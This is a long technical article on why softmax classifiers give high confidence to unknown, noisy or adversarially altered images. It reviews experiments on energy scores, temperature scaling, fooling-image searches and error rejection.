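A classifier with no fox class can label a fox a dog with confidence 0.999 even when the calculation is correct. Softmax divides a fixed total among the known classes, so high confidence means that one class scores far above the others, not that the input resembles it. The confidence also depends on the scale of the logits, which varies between networks for reasons unrelated to the input.

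### Ahead of the other classes

Suppose the cat, dog and toad classifier produces logits of 2, −6 and −6 for one picture and 12, 4 and 4 for another. In both cases cat leads the other two classes by 8, so its probability is

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-8}} = 0.9993$$

The two pictures get identical probabilities, even though their logits differ. If we take a logit as a rough measure of evidence for a class, the first picture has only a little evidence for cat, while the second has more than that for dog and also for toad.

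Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, distinguish scoring highest among the listed classes from belonging to the highest-scoring class. A classifier can label a bird of an unlisted species a nighthawk with confidence near 1 because the bird looks more like a nighthawk than like any other listed bird.

One remedy is to use the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, score each input by the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

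$$S = \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right), \qquad \log(\text{confidence}) = z_{\max} - S$$

S is about 2 for the first picture and 12 for the second, but the confidence doesn't show this difference because the largest logit cancels it. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection", whose "energy" is the negative of S, gives a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 photo got a confidence of 1.0 and a photo of a house number got 0.99, but their values of S were 11.19 and 7.11.

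A high level doesn't guarantee that an input belongs to a known class either. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged, so training doesn't fix the level directly. Liu and colleagues argue that training still tends to raise S on known inputs because it raises the logit of the right class, but an unknown input can have a high S too.

### Scaling up an input to a ReLU network

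The argument so far shows only that a classifier can be highly confident on unknown inputs. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* proves that, for a large family of networks, high confidence is unavoidable on inputs far enough from the training data. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, t) for an input t.

Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums, adds constants and applies the ReLU. A unit either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

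$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Row v_k of the matrix V holds the weights for class k. The boundaries where units switch divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a. Convolutions, residual connections, max and average pooling, and the "leaky" variant of ReLU all preserve this structure.

The theorem assumes a network of this kind, inputs of unlimited size, and no region in which two classes have identical rows of V. Then for almost every input x, the confidence on αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows. The proof has three steps:

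- As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back to it, and there are finitely many regions, so beyond some α the input stays in one region for good.
- In that region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, which rises or falls in a straight line as α grows. The class with the largest slope v_k · x eventually overtakes all the others, whatever the constants are.
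- Its lead over every other class then grows without limit. The confidence is 1 divided by 1 plus a sum of terms e^(−lead), so it tends to 1.

"Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest slope. Such ties are vanishingly rare if the rows differ.

For example, suppose the final region gives logits of 0.5α for cat, 0.3α + 1 for dog and 0.1α + 1 for toad, and the input is already in that region at α = 1. At α = 1 the classifier predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.44, and at α = 10 it predicts "cat" with 0.71. Scaling the same picture further raises the confidence in "cat" to 0.95 at α = 20 and 0.9999 at α = 50.

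If the logits are divided by a constant, α has to be larger, but a confidence threshold will still accept the input once α is large enough. If the network has a trained output for "none of these", the theorem covers that output too. The theorem doesn't determine which class's probability tends to 1, so it may be the rejection class.

Softmax alone does not cause this high confidence. The same paper analyses radial basis function networks, which compute each logit from functions that peak at the training examples and fall toward 0 with distance. Far from all the examples, the logits are all near 0, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

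### What the theorem leaves open

Pixel brightness has a maximum, so an image that is scaled up soon stops being valid. The paper acknowledges that its theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. In its experiments, random noise had to be scaled by a median factor of 1.5 to reach 99.9% confidence on a digit network, and by median factors between 8.1 and 28.1 on three colour-image networks. Nearly all of the scaled noise still received high confidence after being clipped to the valid range, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also doesn't imply anything about a photograph of a fox, which is no brighter than a photograph of a dog.

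Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, think that the scaling argument gives a misleading picture of inputs that fit no class. Scaling up an image scales up its features, the numbers in the last hidden layer from which the network computes its logits. If the features all double, so do the logits (apart from small constants), and the confidence rises. But an image from an unrelated collection tends to have smaller features, and therefore lower confidence, because it lacks the details that the network uses to tell its classes apart.

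They also tried to measure how much harm extrapolation does. They trained networks on five image collections in turn, using the other four as unknown inputs, and calculated how often a random unknown image got a higher uncertainty score than a random known one. The average was 88.4% for a score based on softmax and 92.6% for an estimate of how densely known examples surround the image's features. They attribute the 4.2-point difference mainly to softmax being too confident outside the training data, and the remaining 7.4 points below 100% to overlap, where known and unknown images have the same features. This split assumes that the density estimate is nearly perfect. If it isn't, overlap accounts for less than 7.4 points.

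*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, such as through rotation or added noise, the predicted probabilities moved towards each class's share of the training data. The features shrank in the later layers, so the network's built-in constants determined the output. Images deliberately altered to mislead the network were an exception.

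This is only partly reassuring, because most of the changed images still belonged to a known class and so were not unknown inputs. Also, falling back on the class shares gives low confidence only if the classes are about equally common. With ten equally common classes, the confidence is about 0.1, but a classifier trained on scans of which 95% are healthy would predict "healthy" with a confidence of 0.95.

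Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, rescales the values in a layer to a common mean and spread. A network that uses it is no longer piecewise affine, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that with one such layer, the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network stays bounded however far the input is from the data. Their proof is for networks trained to predict numbers with a squared-error loss. Even if the result also held for a classifier's logits, the classifier could still be very confident, because a lead of 8 for one logit was enough for a confidence of 0.9993.

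### Temperature and the scale of confidence

Dividing every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, changes the confidence without changing the answer:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by the temperature T doesn't change which one is largest. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising T always makes the probabilities more even, unless they are already equal. As T grows, each probability approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes. As T approaches 0, the confidence approaches 1 if one logit is larger than all the others.

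The table applies three temperatures to invented logits for cat, dog and toad. The classifier gets the first picture right and the other two wrong.

| Picture and answer | Logits | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, called a cat | 5, 1, 0 | 0.9996 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Dog, called a cat | 3, 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Fox, called a dog | 0, 3, 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Mean confidence on errors | | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
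| Confident error rate at 0.9 | | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The error rate is two in three at every temperature, but two teams could report mean confidences of 0.93 and 0.59 on the same mistakes by the same network. The effect of a fixed rejection threshold also depends on the temperature. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier answers all three pictures at T = 0.5, two at T = 1, and only the one it gets right at T = 2. Raising the threshold to 0.99 at T = 0.5 would also leave only that picture.

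Training can give networks logits of different scales even when no one sets a temperature. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by making its logits larger. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that, over part of one training run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Increasing weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, continued to improve calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Two networks may therefore differ in mean confidence because of their training settings.

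To compare average confidences fairly, one has to set the scales in the same way. The usual method takes labelled known inputs that played no part in training and picks the T that minimises the average of −log p(true class). Mattei and Loureiro prove that there is a single best value if the classifier gets at least one of these inputs wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, which pushes every confidence towards 1. This can happen just because the set is small, and one safeguard they suggest is never to let T go below 1. Another method picks the T at which average confidence equals accuracy, and it can give a different answer. *Using the same method on different calibration data can also produce different temperatures.*

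*A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) fits one temperature for each trained network on a 5% calibration split, keeps unknown images out of the fitting, and reports results with and without scaling. This makes the networks' confidence comparable on known inputs. Unknown inputs can still get confident outputs after scaling, as *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out, so scaling doesn't make the networks' confidence on them trustworthy.

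Measures that depend only on the order of the confidences are less sensitive to temperature, which can change the order only when there are more than two classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three classes. At T = 1, logits of −2, −3 and −3 give a confidence of 0.576, and logits of 0, −0.1 and −3 give 0.512. At T = 3, the confidences are 0.411 and 0.428, so a classifier that rejects the least confident input first would reject the first input instead of the second. According to the paper, few inputs are likely to change order in this way.

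### The floor of 1/K

No temperature can bring softmax confidence below its minimum of 1/K. That floor disappears if each class has its own independent output, usually the sigmoid function of its logit:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}}$$

These outputs needn't add up to 1. Logits of −6, −6 and −6 give 0.002 for every class, where softmax would give 0.33. The two pictures from the start of this section, which have identical softmax outputs, also get different outputs here. The first has logits of 2, −6 and −6, which give 0.88, 0.002 and 0.002. The second has logits of 12, 4 and 4, which give 0.99999, 0.98 and 0.98, so it appears to fit all three classes.

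Independent outputs can therefore all be low for a fox, but they don't have to be. In the scaling example above, all three logits grow with α, so all three sigmoid outputs would tend to 1. Average confidence from independent outputs also isn't comparable with average confidence from softmax, even for the same number of classes.

### One number from hundreds of features

Confidence loses information in another way, which Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe geometrically. Their main example is ViT-B/16, an image classifier that computes its logits from 768 features. Write φ for the list of features and s(φ) for the confidence. A small change δ in the features changes the confidence by approximately

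$$s(\varphi + \delta) - s(\varphi) \approx \nabla s(\varphi) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient ∇s is the direction in which confidence rises fastest. If δ is at right angles to it, the right-hand side is zero. A space of 768 dimensions has 767 independent directions at right angles to ∇s, and confidence does not change to first order along any of them. Similarly, a small step along the contour of a hillside barely changes one's height.

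The argument holds only near a given input because the gradient points in a different direction at each input. A change that does not affect the classifier's confidence on one image may affect its confidence on another, and a large enough change may affect both. The argument therefore does not show that confidence depends on only one of the 768 features.

The same calculation applies to any smooth score that is a single number, including the energy score, so being flat in 767 directions is not a defect specific to softmax. The flatness matters only if the differences between right and wrong answers lie in those directions.

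A second score adds information to confidence near a given input only if it varies in some direction in which confidence is flat. A score that tracked the colour of the background might well meet this condition and still be useless for finding errors, so Shin and Kim use experiments to find which directions help. Comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class, instead of with those of all training images, improved error detection by 5.6 points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence. Most of what the comparison measured was already in the confidence, and they built their detector, CANARY, on the rest.

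*CORE* (2026) points out that logits reflect only the part of the features that lines up with the final layer's weights. In a classifier with 512 features and ten classes, the logits depend on at most ten combinations of features, so changing the features by any amount in at least 502 independent directions has no effect on the logits. ViT-B/16 has 1,000 classes and only 768 features, so its logits can retain all the information in the features, but information is still lost when softmax confidence reduces the logits to one number.

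Using more of the features won't help if the network gives a fox the same features as a dog. Pearce and colleagues attributed most of the failures they measured to this overlap, and Shin and Kim acknowledge that their detector can't catch an input whose features are typical of the wrong class. Separating the two animals then requires a different network, or a score that uses the image itself or an earlier layer.

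## Experiments with noise and unrecognisable images

An image of random noise belongs to none of a classifier's classes, so it should be one of the easiest inputs to reject. Early experiments found that many classifiers gave it a confident label instead. Some researchers tested random images, which shows how a network typically responds to noise. Others searched for the images that a network labels most confidently, which shows the worst case.

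### Random noise on early networks

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 random images to several classifiers trained on MNIST. Each image had 784 pixels, with each pixel's value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They also gave 1,000 similar colour images to a network trained on CIFAR-10. They counted an image as an error if any class got a probability above 0.5, and otherwise the image was in effect rejected. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

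| Classifier | Error rate | Mean confidence on errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax (digits) | 98.35% | 92.8% | 0.91 |
| Maxout network with independent sigmoids (digits) | 68% | 87.9% | 0.60 |
| Softmax regression (digits) | 59.8% | 70.8% | 0.42 |
| Radial basis function network (digits) | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Convolutional maxout network (CIFAR-10) | 93.4% | 84.4% | 0.79 |

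Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Softmax regression has no hidden layers and computes its logits directly from the pixels.

The 0.5 rule counts an answer as an error only if its confidence is above 0.5, so every mean confidence on errors is above 50%. If the classifiers had to name a digit for every image, they would all have an error rate of 100%, including the radial basis function network. That network's error rate is 0% because it never gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

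The error rate and the mean confidence on errors have to be read together. Ranking by mean confidence on errors alone puts softmax regression first and leaves out the radial basis function network, which made no errors. Replacing softmax with independent sigmoids cut the error rate by 30 percentage points, but mean confidence on the remaining errors was only slightly lower.

The product has a simple meaning:

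$$\text{error rate} \times \bar c_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \text{ wrong}} c_i$$

This measure is the average confidence in wrong answers per tested image, with every rejected image counting as zero. Unlike the mean confidence on errors, it has a value when there are no errors, and it can't rise when a threshold removes the low-confidence ones. But it combines how often the classifier is wrong with how confident it is when wrong. Softmax regression's 0.42 could also come from a classifier that gives wrong answers with full confidence on 42% of the images, or from one whose confidence is barely above 0.5 on 85% of them.

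Goodfellow and colleagues didn't report confident error rates, but their figures put bounds on them. Every error has a confidence of at least 0.5, so 0.5 can replace 1/K in the earlier bound on the confident share. At a level of 0.9, the maxout network with softmax must have made confident errors on at least 27% of the images, and softmax regression on at most 31%. The maxout network was almost certainly worse, although the ranges overlap slightly.

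The errors involved only a few classes. The maxout network often predicted 5 but never 8. The CIFAR-10 network classified 49.7% of its wrongly accepted images as frogs and none as airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships or trucks. A developer concerned about images being misclassified as trucks would therefore learn little from this test, no matter how many noise images it included.

Goodfellow and colleagues then modified the noise by taking one step in the direction that raises the probability of a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, this step succeeded every time for trucks, a class that plain noise had never produced. The success rate was 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class, and 75.3% on average. They also trained a maxout network until it made no errors on plain noise, with no loss of accuracy on real digits, but modified noise could still fool it. An error rate of zero on one kind of noise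 is therefore weak evidence of how a network will handle even a slightly different kind.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "Gaussian noise". About two thirds of the values that Goodfellow and colleagues drew would fall outside the 0 to 1 range of MNIST pixels. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 and clipped the results to the valid range, which sets about 62% of them to exactly 0 or 1. *On Mixup Training* (2019) gave its noise the same mean and variance as the training images. These differences matter because networks built from linear parts tend to become more confident as an input's values grow.

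### Searching for confident labels

Even if a network never classifies noise as an 8, it may still confidently classify some other unrecognisable image as one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for such images. They used LeNet, a small network that classifies digits and had an error rate of 0.94%, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection and had an error rate of 42.6%.

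The search kept one image per class, the one to which the network had so far given the highest probability for that class. At each step it picked a kept image, changed it at random and ran the network on the result. If the new image scored higher for any class than the image kept for that class, it replaced that image. In one version every pixel changed independently, which produced images resembling television static. In the other, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

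On digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, and the images looked nothing like digits. On ImageNet, the patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Static reached a median of only 21.59% after 20,000, but for 45 classes the search found static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence.

These medians aren't comparable with the averages for random noise. A median of 88.11% means that for half of the classes, the network gave the best image found at least that much confidence. It doesn't measure how often a network would encounter such an image by accident.

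The images were also partly specific to the network used in the search. Nguyen and colleagues showed the ImageNet patterns to a second AlexNet that differed only in its random starting weights. It gave 64% of them the same label, but both networks had at least 99% confidence in that label for only 6%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which has a different design, gave the same label to only about a fifth of the images.

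Some of the patterns partly resembled the class they were meant to show. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and people could recognise a few of the images if they already knew the label. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the search only has to find features that distinguish a class from the others, not the whole object. They also retrained both networks with such images as an extra class, with mixed results.

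### Rubbish images and a chosen scale

Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, studied digit classifiers that compare an image with 2,000 learned patterns and raise each match to a power n. A high n lets the closest matches dominate. With n at 2 or 3, the patterns were mostly features shared by several digits, while at 20 or 30 most resembled whole digits. The test error was between 1.4% and 1.8% for all four values.

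Krotov and Hopfield started from noise and repeatedly adjusted the image to bring a classifier's outputs closer to those for a chosen digit, until the image stopped changing. They made 1,000 images this way with each classifier. The images were speckled and unrecognisable when n was 2 or 3, but looked like handwritten digits when n was 20 or 30, so a confident label was reasonable for those.

They then gave each set of images to all four classifiers. The rubbish images made with the n = 2 classifier got a mean confidence of 98.5% from that classifier and about 10%, the minimum for ten classes, from the classifiers with n = 20 and n = 30. Nearly every image must therefore have been close to the minimum on those two.

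The 98.5% depends on a scale that Krotov and Hopfield chose. The classifiers' outputs lie between −1 and 1, and softmax turns them into probabilities after multiplication by a number β, which acts as the inverse of a temperature. If one digit's output is 1 and the other nine are −1, the confidence is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + 9e^{-\beta}}$$

The rubbish inputs receive 98.5% confidence when β is 3.2, which was chosen to match an error rate of about 1.5% on real digits. This is the highest confidence possible at that β, so even a perfect digit could not score higher. The same outputs would give 86% at β = 2 and 99.9% at β = 4.7, the value that best fits the n = 2 classifier.

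Krotov and Hopfield report that their conclusions hold for any β from 2 to ten million. The contrast between the classifiers therefore seems solid, but comparing the 98.5% with another paper's average would be a mistake. A search run directly on the high-power classifiers also found digits instead of rubbish, which is encouraging, though another kind of search might find images that theirs missed.

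### Searches on newer networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated Nguyen and colleagues' searches on AlexNet and two later ImageNet networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also introduced a simpler search, SPOOF, which starts from a black image and changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time. It keeps a change only if it raises the probability of the chosen class. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes, with the average number of images tried per class in the column headings.

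| Network | Static, 8,000 | Static, 50,000 | Patterns, 2,000 | Patterns, 50,000 | SPOOF, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 51.6% | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 79.5% | 92.4% | 99.6% |

The low figure for static in 2014 was due more to the limited search than to AlexNet. With about six times as many attempts, the median confidence rose from 26% to nearly 100%. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a network is safe from such images.

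Newer networks aren't consistently harder to fool. ResNet-50 was harder to fool than AlexNet in longer runs of the older searches, but static fooled ViT-B/16 far more quickly than it fooled the other two. SPOOF needed to change fewer than 4% of the pixels to fool any of the three, so the final images were almost entirely black.

The median hides some failures of the search. SPOOF's mean confidence was 75% on AlexNet and 80% on ResNet-50, far below the medians, because the search did badly on a minority of classes. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.4%, so the search did badly on hardly any classes.

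In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) started from real images that a network classified correctly and changed them as much as possible without changing the network's label. On CIFAR-10, the objects turned into coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label with a confidence of about 1.0. A confidence threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary images rejected none of these.

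Such images are hard to score because the result depends on whether the original label still counts as the true class. If it does, the network is right every time, its calibration error is about zero and its mean confidence on errors is undefined. If the images count as unknown inputs, the same outputs give an error rate of 100% and a mean confidence on errors of about 1.0. Some of the images may still have a true class, because Borji's evidence that people can't recognise them includes a pilot with only five participants, and a second network still recognised 49% of the most heavily changed CIFAR-10 images.

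Like Nguyen and colleagues' patterns, these images are specific to the network used to make them. When Borji made them from ImageNet photographs with one network, a network of a different design kept the label for 10% of them, and for none when Borji changed the photographs more.

### Synthetic images and real unknown objects

Searches are most relevant when someone wants to deceive a classifier, such as a face recognition system. Simple synthetic images are relevant to accidental failures, since a broken or covered camera can produce a plain black picture. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, propose such images as "unit tests". They generated 17 kinds and suggest that a method fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images of that kind. They leave these results out of the overall average because it could hide a serious weakness on one kind.

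Their results suggest that some newer networks are good at rejecting simple synthetic images. They set a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of known images and applied it to a transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. It accepted at most 0.5% of the images in each of the seven tests they highlight, which include plain black, white and grey images. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that outputs often move towards each class's share of the training data as inputs become less familiar. But ConvNeXt, a convolutional network without that pretraining, accepted 60.5% of the images in one of these tests.

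*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports much worse results on photographs from an industrial sorting machine. Its networks recognised foods with 93% to 96% accuracy and a calibration error below 5%. With a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of known foods, they still accepted 62% of synthetic images on average. The 25 kinds of synthetic image included simulated camera failures and photographs with swapped colour channels, some of which resemble real foods. Synthetic images therefore vary widely in difficulty, and a network's success in rejecting black images is weak evidence that it will reject the others.

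A good result on synthetic images does not imply a good result on real unknown objects. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' highlighted tests, the transformer accepted almost no synthetic images, but versions of the same type of transformer accepted 52% to 58% of real unknown objects with the same kind of threshold. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, the best method, which compared patterns in the network's internal features with those of the training images, accepted 0.4% of synthetic images but 36% of unknown foods.

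The two kinds of test can rank methods in opposite orders. *On Mixup Training* compared temperature scaling with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images. Temperature scaling gave lower confidence than mixup on real images from unseen classes but noticeably higher confidence on noise. Similarly, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ViM, a score that combines logits with internal features, was much better than confidence at rejecting real unknown objects with their transformer, but it accepted every plain white image.

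A likely reason that a classifier can reject noise but accept photographs of unfamiliar objects is that those objects share features with its training classes. Noise has unusual features, but a doughnut has nearly the same features as a bagel, which is an ImageNet class. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a transformer with a score based on the distance between an image's features and those of the training classes. It accepted none of the images in the seven synthetic tests, but it accepted 84% of the photographs of doughnuts.

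## Experiments with altered images that still have a true class

An altered image of a 4 still has a true class among the classifier's outputs, unlike an unknown input. Tests on altered images can therefore measure both the classifier's confidence in the wrong class and the probability it gives the right one.

Small changes to an image can cause errors because a network adds up contributions from hundreds or thousands of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that changes too small to notice can all push a score in the same direction and so add up, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. An attacker usually chooses the changes to suit one particular network, so two networks tested "on altered images" may have received different images.

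An altered image keeps its original label only if the changes are small, so testers limit how much each pixel's value may change. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of up to a quarter of the range from black to white on MNIST, whose digits are almost purely black and white and stay readable after such changes. For small colour photographs, a common limit is 8/255 of the range.

### Before and after training on altered images

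Goodfellow and colleagues made the measurements below in 2014. The networks are long out of date, but the figures separate the error rate from confidence unusually clearly. The last column multiplies the two, which gives the total confidence in wrong answers divided by the number of images tested.

| Classifier | Error rate | Mean confidence on errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (digits) | 99.9% | 79.3% | 0.79 |
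| Maxout network (digits) | 89.4% | 97.6% | 0.87 |
| Maxout network trained with random noise (digits) | 90.4% | 97.8% | 0.88 |
| Maxout network trained on altered images (digits) | 17.9% | 81.4% | 0.15 |
| Radial basis function network (digits) | 55.4% | 1.2% | 0.007 |
| Convolutional maxout network (CIFAR-10) | 87.15% | 96.6% | 0.84 |

Adversarial training, which means training on altered images, cut the maxout network's error rate by four fifths but its mean confidence on errors by only a sixth. Training with noise of the same maximum size made no useful difference, so the improvement came from the particular changes made in adversarial training, not from seeing imperfect digits.

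Goodfellow and colleagues call the remaining errors "still highly confident". A reader who saw only their average confidence would underestimate the improvement. The bounds that link mean confidence to the confident share of errors imply that at least 68% of the altered images were misclassified with confidence of 0.9 or more before the training, and at most 16% were afterwards.

With a mean confidence of 81.4% on its errors, the network was probably still overconfident, though far less than before, when its accuracy was 10.6% and its mean confidence on errors was 97.6%. A calibrated classifier's mean confidence on errors can't exceed its accuracy, which was 82.1% on these images, so 81.4% is just within the limit. But a calibrated network would come this close to the limit only if its confidence hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, which is implausible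 for a digit classifier.

Goodfellow and colleagues didn't report the probability each network gave the true class, but it can't be more than what remains after subtracting the confidence in the wrong class. On their errors, the original network gave the right digit a probability of at most 2.4% on average, and the adversarially trained network at most 18.6%.

The error rates also depend on which network the images were altered to fool. The original network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered to fool it, but only 40.9% of those altered to fool the trained network. The test also used the same kind of alteration as the training, so 17.9% is a poor estimate of the trained network's error rate on other kinds.

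### A confidence of 1.2%

A softmax classifier with ten classes can't have a confidence of 1.2%, which is below its floor of 10%. The radial basis function network computes each digit's output separately:

$$p_k = e^{-d_k}$$

Here d_k is a weighted squared distance between the image and a centre for digit k. The output for digit k is near 1 when the image is close to that centre and near 0 when it is far away. The ten outputs needn't add up to 1.

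Suppose the network outputs 0.012 for a wrong digit and 0.001 for each of the other nine. Its confidence is 1.2%. Dividing each output by their sum, 0.021, would turn the outputs into probabilities and raise the confidence to 57%. Much of the difference from the maxout network's 97.6% may therefore come from normalisation.

The right digit's output can't exceed the wrong one's, so it also averages at most 1.2% on errors. With softmax, a low output for the wrong digit would leave more room for the right one.

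Low confidence makes the errors easy to reject. With a threshold of 0.5, at most 2.4% of the errors would be accepted, since a larger share would push their average confidence above 1.2%. The error rate would drop from 55.4% to at most 1.3%. It is less clear how many unaltered digits would be accepted. The network's average confidence on them was 60.6%, which is compatible with accepting nearly all of them or as few as about a fifth.

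Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that such networks don't generalise well. They also tried deeper networks with similar units, but every one that resisted altered images had a high error rate on its training data.

### Rejecting by confidence or by true-class probability

Pang and colleagues compared the two scores on CIFAR-10. They trained one network normally and another on altered images, then set a threshold meant to reject at most 5% of correct answers. The table gives the accuracy among accepted answers.

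| Network and images | No rejection | Rejection by confidence | Rejection by true-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, unaltered | 95.36% | 98.40% | 100% |
| Standard, altered | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained, unaltered | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Adversarially trained, altered | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

The standard network classified about 22 in every 10,000 altered images correctly. Rejecting its least confident answers slightly lowered the accuracy of the rest, because this removed a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones.

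The 100% beside it requires rejecting nearly every image, because the network classifies only 22 in 10,000 correctly. A rule that accepts no wrong answers must reject the other 9,978. Rejecting them prevents errors, but it can't make the network useful.

For the adversarially trained network, confidence helps a little. Even if neither rule rejected any right answers, accepted errors would make up about 40% of all altered images under the confidence rule and 7% under the true-class probability rule. The second rule falls short of 100% because its threshold has to keep most right answers, and some of those have a true-class probability below 1/2, where wrong answers can also fall. A threshold of 1/2 would exclude every error but also reject more right answers.

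Pang and colleagues call true-class probability an oracle because computing it requires the label. Their comparison therefore measures how much a perfect estimate of this probability would help, not how well any usable detector works.

They also argue that a rejector should detect errors rather than alterations. The adversarially trained network classifies more than half of the altered images correctly, and a detector that rejected every altered image would discard those correct answers.

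### Estimating the true-class probability

Corbière and colleagues trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the oracle without the label. They first trained a classifier and fixed its weights. ConfidNet takes the features from the classifier's last hidden layer, passes them through five more layers and outputs a number ĉ between 0 and 1. Training on N labelled images reduces the average squared difference from the true-class probability:

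$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(\hat c(x_i) - p_i(y_i)\bigr)^2$$

Afterwards they adjusted a separate copy of the classifier's feature layers to suit ConfidNet, which left the classifier's own answers unchanged.

The gains on ordinary images were modest. When the threshold accepted 95% of right answers, confidence also accepted 47.50% of the errors on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.94% for ConfidNet. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 67.86% and 62.96%. On MNIST, one network's figure fell from 5.56% to 3.33%. Those percentages match 5 and 3 errors out of 90, so the difference may be only two images.

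A good classifier makes few mistakes on its training images, so ConfidNet has few examples of low true-class probability to learn from. Holding back a tenth of the training images for ConfidNet made error detection slightly better on CIFAR-100 but much worse on MNIST, where the small held-back set also contained few errors.

Altered images are harder to handle because the attacker can also try to distort the estimate. Pang and colleagues computed their learned factor with a small network attached to the classifier's features, and trained it together with the classifier on altered images. Against a longer attack than the one in the table above, their method reached 58.21% accuracy among accepted answers, compared with 57.30% for ordinary adversarial training with confidence as the score. In the earlier test, using the true-class probability itself had raised accuracy by more than 31 points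 over confidence.

Even that gain may not come from the learned factor, because training the factor may have improved the classifier itself. In another of their comparisons, plain confidence from the jointly trained network seems to have done just as well, with 58.49% against 58.39%.

Pang and colleagues' estimate of how hard the factor is to learn helps explain the small gain. They treat learning it to within 0.05 as a classification problem with 20 classes. To withstand attacks, the extra network would have to solve that problem on altered images, and the original classifier fails at much the same task.

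Their method did make it harder to fool the classifier and the rejector together. On CIFAR-10, this took pixel changes about 2.6 times as large as fooling the classifier alone.

They report a much higher accuracy for accepted answers, 84.32%, under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. This figure isn't comparable with the others because AutoAttack returns the altered image when it succeeds and the original when it fails. All the right answers in that test therefore came from unaltered images, and the rejector only had to separate these from altered ones.

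### Robust networks compared with ordinary ones

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) made a much broader comparison in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They took 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and trained ordinary counterparts with the same architectures. They plotted each network's mean confidence on right answers against its mean confidence on wrong ones.

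On unaltered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the ordinary networks were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers, while the robust networks were generally less confident in both. When an attack used the network's internal details, ordinary networks became more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Rejecting low-confidence answers would then tend to remove right answers first, as it did in Pang and colleagues' test of a standard network.

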